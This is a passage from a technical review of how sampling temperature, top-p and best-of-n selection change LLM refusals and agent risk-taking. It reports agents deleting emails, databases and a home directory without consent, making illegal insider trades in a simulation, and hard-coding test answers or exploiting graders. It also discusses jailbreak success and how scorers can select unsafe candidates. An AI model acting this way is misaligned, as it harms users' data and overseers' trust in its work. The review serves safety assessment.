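A larger study, Prasad and Pal's *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (2026), varied temperature together with quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. It tested nine models at three levels of precision and six temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 161 configurations and about 322,000 responses. A panel of six judge models labelled the responses. Flip rates rose sharply with temperature in the more vulnerable models, even where average attack success changed only modestly. The highest flip rate was 53.0%, at a temperature of 1, and is not an estimate for a typical model.

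Prasad and Pal found that quantization and temperature did not generally worsen each other's effects. Their index of the combined effect ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, and the two changes together usually did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. Quantization to 4 bits left attack success the same or lower in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model at full precision, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

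This is good news for a deployer who runs a compressed model at a moderate temperature, but that model still needs testing. Kaya found that one 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts 10.3 percentage points less often than the original. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful replies 6.2 points more often when Kaya supplied a compliant opening. Both tests used greedy decoding, so temperature played no part.

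Smaller experiments also disagree about whether higher temperatures make models more or less harmful on average. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always made Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no discernible effect on Mistral-based ones. *Q-resafe* (2025) gives an example where lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 turned a safe reply into an unsafe one. One reply at each setting is weak evidence, because a model that sometimes complies could have produced either reply at either temperature.

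This evidence doesn't support a general rule that lower temperatures are safer. If the model's most likely response to a harmful prompt is to comply, greedy decoding makes it comply every time. A lower temperature does help with requests the model already refuses firmly, which probably include most plainly harmful requests to a well-trained model.

### Top-p on its own

There is much less evidence about top-p than about temperature. Larsen turned top-p off, and Howard and colleagues kept one truncation scheme per model. The best evidence comes from Chouldechova and colleagues, who found that the share of prompts with at least one harmful reply also rose as top-p increased, while the average for a single reply stayed flat.

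That fits the refuse/comply example, in which a top-p of 0.9 removed the rare "comply". Top-p removes rare refusals in the same way. If "comply" is 3 points ahead at a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.9 raises compliance from 95.3% to 100%. Lowering top-p should therefore reduce the flip rate more reliably than it reduces average compliance, though nobody seems to have published a direct test of this on current models.

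Top-p also affects whether replies at high temperatures are readable. When Howard and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with its default top-p of 0.9, their detector flagged 70.5% of replies as degenerate text at a temperature of 1.5, and 99.97% at 2. They switched that model to a different truncation rule. Garbled text is neither a refusal nor useful help with a harmful request, but a scorer that looks only for refusal phrases would count nearly all of it as compliance. Any refusal rate measured at a high temperature should be reported with a count of garbled replies.

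### Refusal-gated decoding

Some developers want a high temperature because it makes output more varied, for example in creative writing. Refusal-gated decoding, which Howard and colleagues propose, keeps the high temperature for ordinary requests and uses greedy decoding for refusals. It works as follows:

1. The engine processes the prompt once and keeps the intermediate results in memory, so that later steps don't repeat the work.
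2. The model generates up to three tokens greedily. After each one, the software compares the text so far with a list of known refusal openings. The single token "I" passes, because it could still become "I'm sorry".
3. If the text no longer fits any opening on the list, the software throws the tokens away and samples a reply from the original prompt at the requested temperature.
4. If the text still fits after three tokens, greedy decoding continues. The software returns the finished reply if it still fits a refusal opening. Otherwise it discards the text and samples as in step 3.

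The list combines common refusal phrases with 2 to 20 openings learned for each model. The software discards the trial tokens, so for requests that pass, the gate does not change the probabilities from which the model samples its reply.

Howard and colleagues tested seven open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. At a temperature of 2, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the refusals given under greedy decoding, and the gate raised this to 98.3%. The difference between ordinary sampling and the gate is larger when someone tries repeatedly. The table shows the share of prompts refused under greedy decoding for which at least one of ten samples was a coherent reply that didn't refuse, with the range across the seven models.

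| Temperature | Ordinary sampling | Refusal-gated decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.2–17.2% | 1.3–9.6% |
| 1.5 | 5.9–25.8% | 1.4–11.2% |
| 2.0 | 14.5–38.2% | 1.5–11.9% |

The first row matters most for deployment because a temperature of 1 is a common default. Qwen2.5-7B, the model at the top of that range, would have refused all of these prompts in a test at temperature 0. At temperature 1, about one in six of the prompts would have produced a reply other than a refusal within ten tries. Not all of those replies would be harmful, since some of the refused prompts were harmless.

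The gate added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time for requests that the model doesn't refuse, whereas generating a full greedy reply first would nearly double it. A variant skips the trial tokens when a small classifier confidently predicts the outcome from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. This variant added at most 0.5%, but the timing for six of the seven models didn't include running the classifier.

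The gate misses some refusals because their wording isn't on its list. Qwen2.5-7B was the worst case, with about 20% of its greedy refusals going on to sampling and about a fifth of those becoming non-refusals. More fundamentally, the gate can only preserve refusals that greedy decoding would give, so it offers no protection when the model answers a harmful request greedily. The operator also needs control of the serving software, so a customer of a hosted model can't add the gate.

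### Harmless requests and frontier models

Refusal-gated decoding preserves mistaken refusals along with correct ones. One of the three test sets, XSTest, has 200 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 harmless ones that look suspicious. Gemma-4-E2B refused 221 of the 450 under greedy decoding, so at least 21 of its refusals were of harmless prompts, and the gate would tend to repeat them at every temperature. The exact number is uncertain. Three people checked 50 of the judges' labels, and the majority disagreed with five, all of them answers that the judges had labeled as refusals.

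Little is known about how temperature affects refusals of harmless requests in general. For Llama 3.1 8B on XSTest, the share of replies that correctly refused or answered fell from 93.7% at a temperature of 1 to 89.7% at 2. That measure combines harmful and harmless prompts and counts garbled replies as errors, so it can't show whether the model refused more harmless requests. The refuse/comply arithmetic suggests that a higher temperature should make a model answer some harmless requests it would otherwise refuse, and refuse some it would otherwise answer.

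Evidence on frontier models is also scarce. *Jailbroken* (2023) found that the strongest attacks on GPT-4 worked about as well at a temperature of 1 as under greedy decoding, but that model is several generations old. Outsiders can't run Larsen's experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2, because customers can no longer set the temperature. They can still send each prompt several times and measure the flip rate at the provider's settings, which is the rate users will experience.

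These results are harder to extend to current agents because Howard and colleagues switched reasoning off in every model that offered it. When a model reasons first, its opening tokens are part of the reasoning, and whether it refuses may depend on hundreds of tokens sampled before the visible reply begins. An agent may also start its turn with a tool call, so there may be no opening apology for a test or a gate to detect.

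## How sampling changes risk-taking by agents

As with refusals, whether a higher temperature makes an agent more dangerous depends on which action was already likely. In a simulated insider-trading decision, a higher temperature increased one model's violations tenfold, slightly reduced another's and left three others at zero.

### Three meanings of risk-taking

Researchers use "risk-taking" for at least three kinds of behaviour, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

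In economics, risk-taking usually means choosing a gamble with more variable payoffs. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) includes 10,000 questions in which a safe and a risky lottery have the same average payoff and differ only in how much the payoffs vary. For example, a model might choose between an even chance of 700 or 300 and an even chance of 900 or 100. Neither choice is wrong, and the second gamble is a problem only if the agent's owner wanted caution.

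Safety testers more often use "risk-taking" to mean taking a prohibited action, which is measured by the violation rate. A prohibited action can reduce financial uncertainty. For example, a trader with inside information about a merger faces less financial uncertainty than an honest trader, but the trade is illegal.

The third meaning is acting without asking when the action cannot be undone. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions escalated from archiving a limited set of items to large-scale deletion. The agent carried out the deletion and reported success, without asking for confirmation or mentioning that it was irreversible. The deletion followed the instructions, so a count of broken rules would not include this failure.

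### An insider-trading decision at eleven temperatures

The most detailed evidence on prohibited actions comes from an appendix to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), a paper on moral consistency. The appendix uses a scenario that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published earlier, in which the model plays an agent at a trading firm and a scripted history leads up to a single decision. According to *When Agents Collude* (2026), which reuses the scenario, the firm is WhiteStone and the agent has inside information about a possible merger involving a company named Linear Group. Buying Linear Group's shares is the violation.

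Libert and colleagues ran seven models at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p set to 1 to avoid truncation. They drew 300 samples for each model at each temperature, or 23,100 in all.

| Model | Violation rate at temperature 0 | What happened as temperature rose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% | Rose to 53.3% at 0.6, then fell |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% | Rose to about 30% at 0.7 and stayed there |
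| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | Between 59% and 76% at every temperature | Declined slightly |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | About zero | No change |

The seventh model was Llama 3.3 70B, which Libert and colleagues don't assign to any of these groups.

DeepSeek's increase is too large to be due to chance. With 300 samples, the 95% intervals are roughly 3% to 9% at temperature 0 and 48% to 59% at 0.6. The exact position of the peak is less certain, since neighbouring temperatures could differ by a few points by chance. For Qwen3, more than half of the increase came between 0 and 0.3, so most of the benefit of temperature 0 was already lost at 0.3, a setting many developers would consider cautious.

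If greedy decoding at temperature 0 were perfectly repeatable, each model would have violated the rule in either all of its 300 samples or none. But DeepSeek violated it in 16, and Mistral Small in no more than about three quarters. Small numerical differences in the serving engine can change the course of a run, as they do with refusals, but some requests may also never have run at temperature 0. In either case, an operator who requested temperature 0 from DeepSeek would still have got an illegal trade in about one of every 19 runs.

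Libert and colleagues also repeated the 300-sample test six times at fixed temperatures and found that the results varied by 3 to 10 percentage points, as much at low temperatures as at high ones. They take this as evidence that temperature 0 does not make a test reproducible. But if the figure is the difference between the highest and lowest of the six results, most of it is sampling error. For a model with a true violation rate of 30%, that difference would average almost 7 points from sampling error alone. The mixed outcomes at temperature 0 are better evidence for their conclusion.

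The flat line for GPT-5 may not show the effect of temperature, since the model rejects that parameter, according to OpenAI's documentation. If a gateway dropped the value, all eleven GPT-5 results came from the default temperature. They would still show that GPT-5 didn't make the trade at that setting. The zeros for Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-OSS 120B don't have this problem.

### When a lower temperature raises the risk

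Much of this pattern also appears in a choice between one prohibited action and one permitted action, like the refuse/comply example. The table shows how often an agent takes the prohibited action when that action's score is 1 lower than the permitted action's, and when it is 1 higher.

| Temperature | Prohibited action scores 1 lower | Prohibited action scores 1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |
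| 0.3 | 3% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% |
| 1.0 | 27% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 34% | 66% |

As the temperature rises, an agent in the middle column gets riskier, as Qwen3 did, while one in the right-hand column gets slightly safer, as Mistral Small did. An operator who lowered the temperature of an agent in the right-hand column as a precaution would make the violation more common. A low temperature is safe only when the agent's most likely action is safe.

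The same arithmetic can account for the models that never took the prohibited action in testing, if that action scored much lower than the alternative. With a score 10 lower, an agent takes the prohibited action about once in 22,000 tries at a temperature of 1, so it will almost certainly not appear in 300 samples.

DeepSeek's results don't fit as well. With two options, raising the temperature can increase the less likely one's probability to at most 50%, and can't then reduce it. The results probably differ because an agent's decision takes many tokens, often including reasoning before the action. Suppose the agent can start reasoning in three ways. The first has a probability of 40% and always ends without a trade. The other two have a probability of 30% each and always end in a trade. Greedy decoding always takes the first route, so the agent never trades. At a temperature of 0.1 it trades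 in 10% of runs, at 0.2 in 32%, at 0.5 in 53% and at 1 in 60%.

That is close to the steep rise in DeepSeek's results, although it doesn't explain the fall above 0.6. Perhaps other lines of reasoning that end without a trade become common at higher temperatures, but Libert and colleagues did not test an explanation. The example also shows that when an agent reasons before acting, greedy decoding may not produce its most likely action. At a temperature of 1 the agent trades more often than not, but a test with greedy decoding would never show a trade. An assessor who wants to rely on a low temperature has to test the agent at that temperature, because its usual behaviour at a higher one may be different.

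### Rewording moved the results further

In a second experiment, Libert and colleagues kept the temperature at 0.7 and changed details of the scenario that should make no moral difference. They varied the names of the AI system, company, manager, stock and tools, along with the formatting and the wording of the messages. They also tried combinations of these changes, including a full rewrite. They again drew 300 samples per model for each version.

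| Model | Range across temperatures, original wording | Range across rewordings, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 48 points | 70.7 points |
| Qwen3 235B | About 28 points | 48.7 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 17 points | 71.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Not stated | 88.7 points |

Llama 3.3 70B never made the trade under certain company names but made it in 88.7% of samples for other versions. Across the four models, changing the wording and sentence structure had by far the strongest effect, while changing only the stock, the tools or the manager's name had a weak to moderate effect.

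The comparison somewhat favors rewording, because the researchers chose how many versions to write and how different to make them, and a range over more versions tends to be wider. Even so, the ranking is the same for every model with both figures. A wording that raises the prohibited action's score by 2 can move an agent from the middle column of the earlier table to the right-hand column, which no change of temperature can do.

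This also limits what the temperature results can support. Libert and colleagues varied temperature only with the original wording, and varied the wording only at a temperature of 0.7, so we don't know whether DeepSeek's violations would still rise with temperature under a different company name, or whether Mistral Small's would still fall. The tenfold increase shows that such effects happen, but someone assessing a DeepSeek agent would need to measure their size on the agent's own task.

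Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B made no illegal trades in 27,000 reworded samples. Libert and colleagues doubt that this is enough to show that the models reliably avoid insider trading, because they may have learned in training to recognise this published scenario and refuse it. Every reworded version kept the same underlying structure, so the results are consistent with both explanations.

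Because of that doubt, they wrote three new scenarios for their main study. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but is instructed not to intervene without a manager's approval. The others concern selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer and disclosing details of a data policy. They tested nine models, all at a temperature of 0.7. Rewording one of these scenarios changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the measured action by up to 99 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, the change was up to 97 points.

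These models are newer than the ones that never traded, and both options in the new scenarios are defensible, so a large change doesn't mean that violations rose. The change does show that consistent behavior on a well-known test is a poor guide to how consistently a company's models will behave on an unfamiliar one. The new scenarios don't yet provide evidence about temperature.

### Gambles, portfolios and betting

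For gambles, there is a good theoretical account of what temperature does. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that sampling a token is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of choice. The decision-maker gives each option i a fixed score u_i, adds random noise, and picks the option with the highest total:

U_i = u_i + T × e_i

Here e_i is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. Temperature multiplies the noise but not the scores. It therefore changes how reliably the model's choices follow its risk preference, but not the preference itself.

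Buchanan and Foster measured the risk preferences of twelve models by asking them to choose between two investment portfolios and answer with a single letter. All twelve were risk averse, meaning they gave up some expected return to avoid variability. The temperature was 1 throughout, so the study has no direct evidence on the effect of temperature, but its estimates can be used to work out what the theory predicts.

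One example compares a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% to one with 12% and 20%. Ministral 3 8B was the most risk averse of the twelve models, but even its estimated preferences slightly favour the second portfolio, because the extra return makes up for the extra risk. According to the formula, it would choose the second portfolio 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 90% of the time at 0.1. Lowering a cautious model's temperature can therefore make it choose the riskier option more often.

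The same temperature can also produce very different amounts of randomness in different models. A given improvement in a portfolio raised its score about 38 times as much in Gemma 4 31B as in Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 1, Gemma would almost always choose the same portfolio in the example, while Llama's choice would be close to a coin flip. Moving an agent to a new model without adjusting the temperature can therefore change how random its choices are.

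Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at five temperatures each, from 0 to 1.5 for GPT-4o and from 0 to 1 for Claude. At each temperature, each model made 300 choices among gambles on coloured balls in an urn and 300 among insurance claims that might need investigation. Helzner estimated how closely the choices followed expected value as each model appeared to judge it. This measures decision quality rather than appetite for risk, since a poor choice can be too bold or too timid.

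In both tasks, GPT-4o picked the best-value option less often as the temperature rose. On the gambles, Helzner's index fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at 1.5. If sampling noise were the only reason for poor choices, the index should, according to the formula, have fallen fivefold between 0.3 and 1.5, but it only halved. This suggests that much of GPT-4o's inconsistency had causes other than sampling noise, though the estimates are too imprecise to show how much.

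Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no clear trend in either task, but Helzner does not call this proof of no effect. On the insurance task, a slope would have had to be about twelve times as steep as Claude's estimated slope for the study to detect it reliably, and the study would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. The temperature setting applied both when each model wrote an assessment of every option and when it then chose among them, so a worse choice could come from a worse assessment.

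Another null result comes from *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), in which models played a simulated slot machine. Llama 3.1 8B played with either a fixed bet or bets of its own choosing, at four temperatures and with four groups of prompts. The difference in bankruptcies between fixed and variable betting stayed stable across all 16 combinations, so the effect of letting the model set its own bets doesn't seem to depend on temperature. The total number of bankruptcies could still rise or fall with temperature.

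Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested a game in which one option had more variable payoffs. In one version, a player could choose Top, which paid $800 or $100 depending on the opponent's move, or Bottom, which paid $100 or $200. Three open-weight models answered without reasoning first, at temperatures between 0.25 and 2. Higher temperatures pushed their choices toward an even split. Gemma 4 31B chose Top 92% of the time at a temperature of 1, so raising the temperature should make it choose the more variable option less often.

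Temperature has little effect on choices when the gap between scores is wide. In a separate task, Foster told models to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter the rest of the time. When the two probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 chose the likelier letter in all 23,040 immediate answers across the temperatures Foster kept. Reasoning had a similar effect in the game. Six models that reasoned first, run at a temperature of 1 where the interface allowed it, chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time. A reasoning agent at a high temperature setting may therefore act almost the same way every time in some decisions and, judging by DeepSeek, vary widely in others.

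### Crisis simulations and repeated games

Wargames with language models offer almost no evidence on whether temperature makes a model more aggressive. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) introduced a much-used design in which eight simulated nations, all run by the same model, choose from a list of actions over 14 days, and researchers score the actions by severity. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) used a version in which scores ran from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Escalation is closest to the third meaning of risk-taking, because the rules allow every action on the list but some can't be undone.

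The 2025 study ran each simulation ten times, at a temperature of 0.5 for Llama and 1.0 for the other models. Because it tested each model at only one temperature, it can't show the effect of temperature. Any difference between Llama and the other models could be partly due to Llama's lower temperature.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) varied the temperature of four OpenAI models from 0.2 to 1.2. Each model advised the president of the United States during a simulated crisis with China over Taiwan. The researchers drew 20 replies at a time and scored how much they differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. They treated a score of 0.25 as a sign of some real difference. Inconsistency rose steadily with temperature, and all four models scored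 above 0.25 even at 0.2.

Advice can be inconsistent without being risky. Shrivastava and colleagues show two GPT-4 replies with a high inconsistency score of 0.73, and both start with diplomacy through the United Nations. One would then withdraw a damaged destroyer for repairs, while the other would spend $200 million on automated defences and allow naval crews to use non-lethal means. Neither reply is a rush to war, but a president would want to know that the model gives both.

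Shrivastava and colleagues also reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, and took one greedy reply to each version. For most models, this produced about as much inconsistency as sampling at a temperature of 0.2, and less than sampling at 1. This looks like the opposite of the insider-trading result, where rewording mattered more than temperature. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. The similarity of two long texts changes gradually, while a small change in wording can flip a yes-or-no decision by reversing which option scores higher.

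In repeated games, as in long agent runs, one random move can change the rest of the run. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) reports 250 repeated prisoner's dilemma games of up to 50 turns with Mixtral, an older open model, at a temperature of 0.1. Against an opponent that never betrayed it, Mixtral sometimes betrayed in over 60% of turns and sometimes hardly at all. The paper attributes this variation to the small amount of randomness at that temperature. That is plausible, but all the games ran at the same temperature, so the results don't separate the effect of temperature from that of the model or the prompt.

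### Acting without asking

There is least evidence on how temperature affects destructive action without consent, the kind of risk-taking behind several recent accidents. Besides the Replit database deletion, *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists two cases. In one, an OpenClaw agent deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta. She said the agent had lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history. In the other, a sub-agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got the path to a folder wrong and deleted the user's home directory.

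A lower temperature would not have restored the lost instruction, since the model can't follow an instruction that is no longer in its input. The cause of the wrong path is less clear, because one unlucky token can produce such an error, but a model can also make it under greedy decoding. If an agent's most likely response to a drastic instruction is to carry it out, as in the mass deletion that *AgentAbstain* describes, a lower temperature should make it less likely to stop and ask first.

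*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) varied the temperature of an assistant for an electricity grid's control room. The assistant needed permission to act. Between temperatures of 0 and 0.7, the share of runs in which it chose the right tool fell from 96.8% to 91.9%, and the share of outputs that the software couldn't read rose from 0.4% to 3.4%. The drop in correct tool choices amounts to six more errors in 124 runs, which could be chance.

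The software around the model checked each request and blocked actions that needed approval in every run at every temperature. When the researchers switched off the approval check, all 45 requests that should have waited for permission went through. The protection came from the check rather than the model, so it didn't depend on how the model sampled its tokens. An operator can add a check like this even to a hosted model whose temperature only the provider controls. However, it covers only actions listed in advance, so a rule written for a "delete" tool can miss an agent that deletes files through a general command line.

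## Choosing the best of several candidates by score

An agent that draws 16 candidate actions and executes the highest-scoring one can be safer or more dangerous than an agent that draws only one, depending mostly on how the scorer rates the few unsafe candidates.

### The procedure and where agents use it

Best-of-n and reranking both pick the candidate with the highest score. In an agent, a candidate can be a whole run, a single step or a code patch.

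When the candidates are whole runs, the agent attempts the task n times, and a judge or test suite compares the results to choose one. *EGSS* (2026) describes this choice as a bottleneck in software repair, because the selector usually doesn't use the debugging evidence from each run.

Step-level selection chooses among candidate actions during the run. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a model proposed four or eight commands at every turn, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95. A second, stronger model saw the whole list and picked the command it judged most likely to make progress, and the software executed only that command. The method used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary run.

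For code patches, the scorer is often a set of tests. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a system that tests whether each patch fixes the reported bug and leaves existing behaviour intact, then submits the patch with the highest pass rate. *SynthFix* (2026), a system for repairing security flaws, draws 16 candidates, one by greedy decoding and the rest at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. It discards any that fail checks such as compiling or passing visible tests, ranks the remaining candidates, and keeps the greedy one unless another ranks higher. Anyone assessing such a system has to record the mix of temperatures, the checks, the ranking model and the rule for falling back on the greedy candidate.

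### The same candidates under different scorers

The table shows how often best-of-n returns an unsafe candidate under four scorers, assuming that 1% of an agent's candidates are unsafe and that the draws are independent.

| Candidates | Unsafe always ranked first | Unsafe ranked above 90% of safe candidates | Score unrelated to safety | Unsafe always ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
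| 4 | 3.9% | 2.9% | 1% | Almost zero |
| 16 | 14.9% | 3.1% | 1% | Almost zero |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.002% | 1% | Almost zero |

If the scorer always ranks unsafe candidates first, it selects one whenever at least one appears, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^n. If it always ranks them last, it selects one only when all n candidates are unsafe. A test without the selection layer measures only the first row.

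In the third column, an unsafe candidate wins only if the sample contains no safe candidate from the top tenth. Such samples are fairly common with 16 candidates and very rare with 100, so the risk first rises with n and then falls. A result at one value of n is therefore a poor guide to the risk at another.

A scorer built competently and in good faith can still rank unsafe candidates first. If it rates only progress on the task, it may correctly give the top score to a command that copies the answer or deletes whatever is blocking the build.

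The 1% figure is realistic for some kinds of misbehaviour. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, found attempts to exploit the task or its grader in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%. The rate can be much higher when the instructions are unclear. In *EvilGenie* (2025), three coding agents hard-coded the expected test answers on 0% to 2.1% of 145 clear problems, but on 22% to 44% of ambiguous ones. There were only nine ambiguous problems, so the second range is very rough.

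The worst case is more severe when an agent selects among candidates at every step. If 1% of candidates are unsafe and a run has 20 independent steps, 18% of runs that sample one candidate per step would contain an unsafe action. With best-of-16 selection at each step and a scorer that always ranks unsafe candidates first, the share would rise to 96%.

### How far selection can move the output

The usual measure of how much best-of-n changes a model's behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a distance between probability distributions measured in nats. For best-of-n it is at most

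log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. To derive this, give every possible output a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its score. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile, while the best of n draws has the density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)), which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n draws, log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula. It is exact if no two outputs have the same score, and ties make the divergence smaller.

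The limit is 1.84 nats at n = 16 and only 3.62 at n = 100, but even a small limit allows a large increase in harm. In the worst case from the table, best-of-16 raises the unsafe rate from 1% to 14.9%, and that change accounts for only 0.27 nats. A limit of 1.84 nats alone would allow an event's probability to rise from 1% to 55%.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) gives a more useful limit: best-of-n multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most n. For a 1% event and 16 candidates, the ceiling is 16%, close to the worst case of 14.9%. At n = 100, the ceiling is 100%, so it offers no protection. Both limits apply to a single selection, so an agent that selects at each of 40 steps can drift much further over a run.

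### When the score rises and quality falls

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the scorer's rating, or proxy reward, from the true quality it is meant to measure. Inference-time reward hacking occurs when stronger selection, such as choosing from more candidates (a larger n), keeps raising the average rating and the divergence from the base model while true quality falls. The hacking threshold is the point at which true quality peaks.

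With more candidates, the top-scoring one is more likely to be one that the scorer has overrated. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, average true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem therefore allows scorers that help at every n, although the paper calls reward hacking inevitable. With the scorer in the table's third column, safety worsens and then improves as n grows.

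They study three ways to limit the damage:

- Soft best-of-n picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. It works like a temperature of 1/λ applied to whole candidates.
- Best-of-Poisson varies the number of candidates at random, using one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. This closely approximates the theoretically best trade-off between the score and the divergence, with only one parameter to set.
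- HedgeTune takes a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores and calculates the setting at which true quality peaks.

The first two make selection adjustable, and HedgeTune finds a good setting. It needs a one-time sample of true scores, perhaps from a judge too expensive to run on every request. Finding a good setting is harder for safety than for ordinary quality. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, a sample of 1,000 labelled outputs will contain only about ten unsafe ones, and perhaps none of those will be among the top-scoring outputs.

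Khalaf and colleagues first drew 60,000 responses to one prompt and deliberately made the scorer wrong at the top of its range. Even when it misscored only the top 5% of responses, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n with roughly 50 or more candidates. The second experiment used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, with small reward models trained to imitate a larger one. In some of these runs, true reward rose and then fell, and tuning recovered the peak. When a scorer was wrong throughout, ignoring it worked best. The "true" reward here was another model's score, and neither experiment measured unsafe actions.

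### The dispute over whether best-of-n is optimal

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much true reward best-of-n loses compared with a good alternative policy. They assume that the true reward is a number worth averaging and that the scorer has a small squared error on the model's ordinary outputs. They also assume that the model already produces good responses reasonably often, a property known as coverage. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss is at most

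C/n + √n × ε

where C is larger when good responses are rarer and ε is the scorer's typical error. More candidates shrink the first term, because a good response is more likely to appear. They enlarge the second, because the search reaches unusual outputs that the scorer rates badly. Even with the best n, the guaranteed loss shrinks only as fast as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves ε. If ε is 0.001, that is the difference between 0.01 and 0.001, again ignoring constants.

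The proposed alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives no weight to outputs that score below a cutoff. Above the cutoff, an output's weight grows only in proportion to its score, so one very high score can't dominate the selection. A separate parameter sets how cautious the method is. The method's guarantee does not get worse as the number of candidates, n, increases.

The pessimistic method did much better than best-of-n with a weak scorer, but this advantage disappeared with good ones. On school mathematics questions, with 8,192 candidates from a small model, best-of-n with the weakest of four scorers reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, whereas the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest scorer, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. The setup favoured the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues tuned its caution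 parameter but ran best-of-n at a single very large n.

Sriraman and Block reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n by using different measures. They judge it by win rate, which is how often the selected response is truly better than an ordinary draw from the same model, and they measure the scorer's error by how often it ranks two ordinary draws in the wrong order. Under these assumptions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches the best possible method up to a logarithmic factor, but too large an n still leads to reward hacking.

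To prevent that, they propose drawing n candidates and picking at random from the top 1/M of them. This multiplies any outcome's probability by at most about M, however large n is. In the 1% example with unsafe candidates always ranked first, picking at random from the top quarter gives an unsafe rate of 4% with either 16 or 100 candidates, while best-of-n gives 14.9% with 16 and 63.4% with 100.

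The two results are compatible because they use different measures of loss. A win rate counts a deleted database and a slightly clumsy reply the same way, as one lost comparison each. Sriraman and Block explain that the examples behind Huang and colleagues' negative result rely on rare outputs with extreme rewards, which hardly affect the win rate. Those rare outputs are what a safety assessor worries about. Expected loss is therefore the more relevant measure for an agent that can cause serious damage, provided the reward reflects how bad the damage is.

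Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider Huang and colleagues' method too conservative and instead subtract a penalty from the scores of unusual candidates. They train a small network to predict the scorer's internal features on typical responses, and treat a response as unusual if the prediction error is large. On the same kind of school mathematics questions, best-of-n accuracy without the penalty peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%.

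On a set of harder reasoning questions, best-of-n fell from 17.3% to 1.7% without the penalty and from 18.5% to 11.0% with it. Ranking by the penalty alone did best and still scored 22.1% at 512 candidates, so including the reward model at that point made the results worse.

For agents, such a penalty does not protect against unsafe actions that are typical of the model, and it can count against cautious steps that the model rarely takes, such as stopping to ask for approval.

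### A safety filter before the ranking

A system that filters out unsafe candidates and ranks only the rest can still return an unsafe output, as Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They call it "safety hacking" when the system selects an unsafe output that passed the filter. If 1% of all draws are unsafe but pass the filter and outscore every safe candidate, the system returns an unsafe output about 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 99% with 500.

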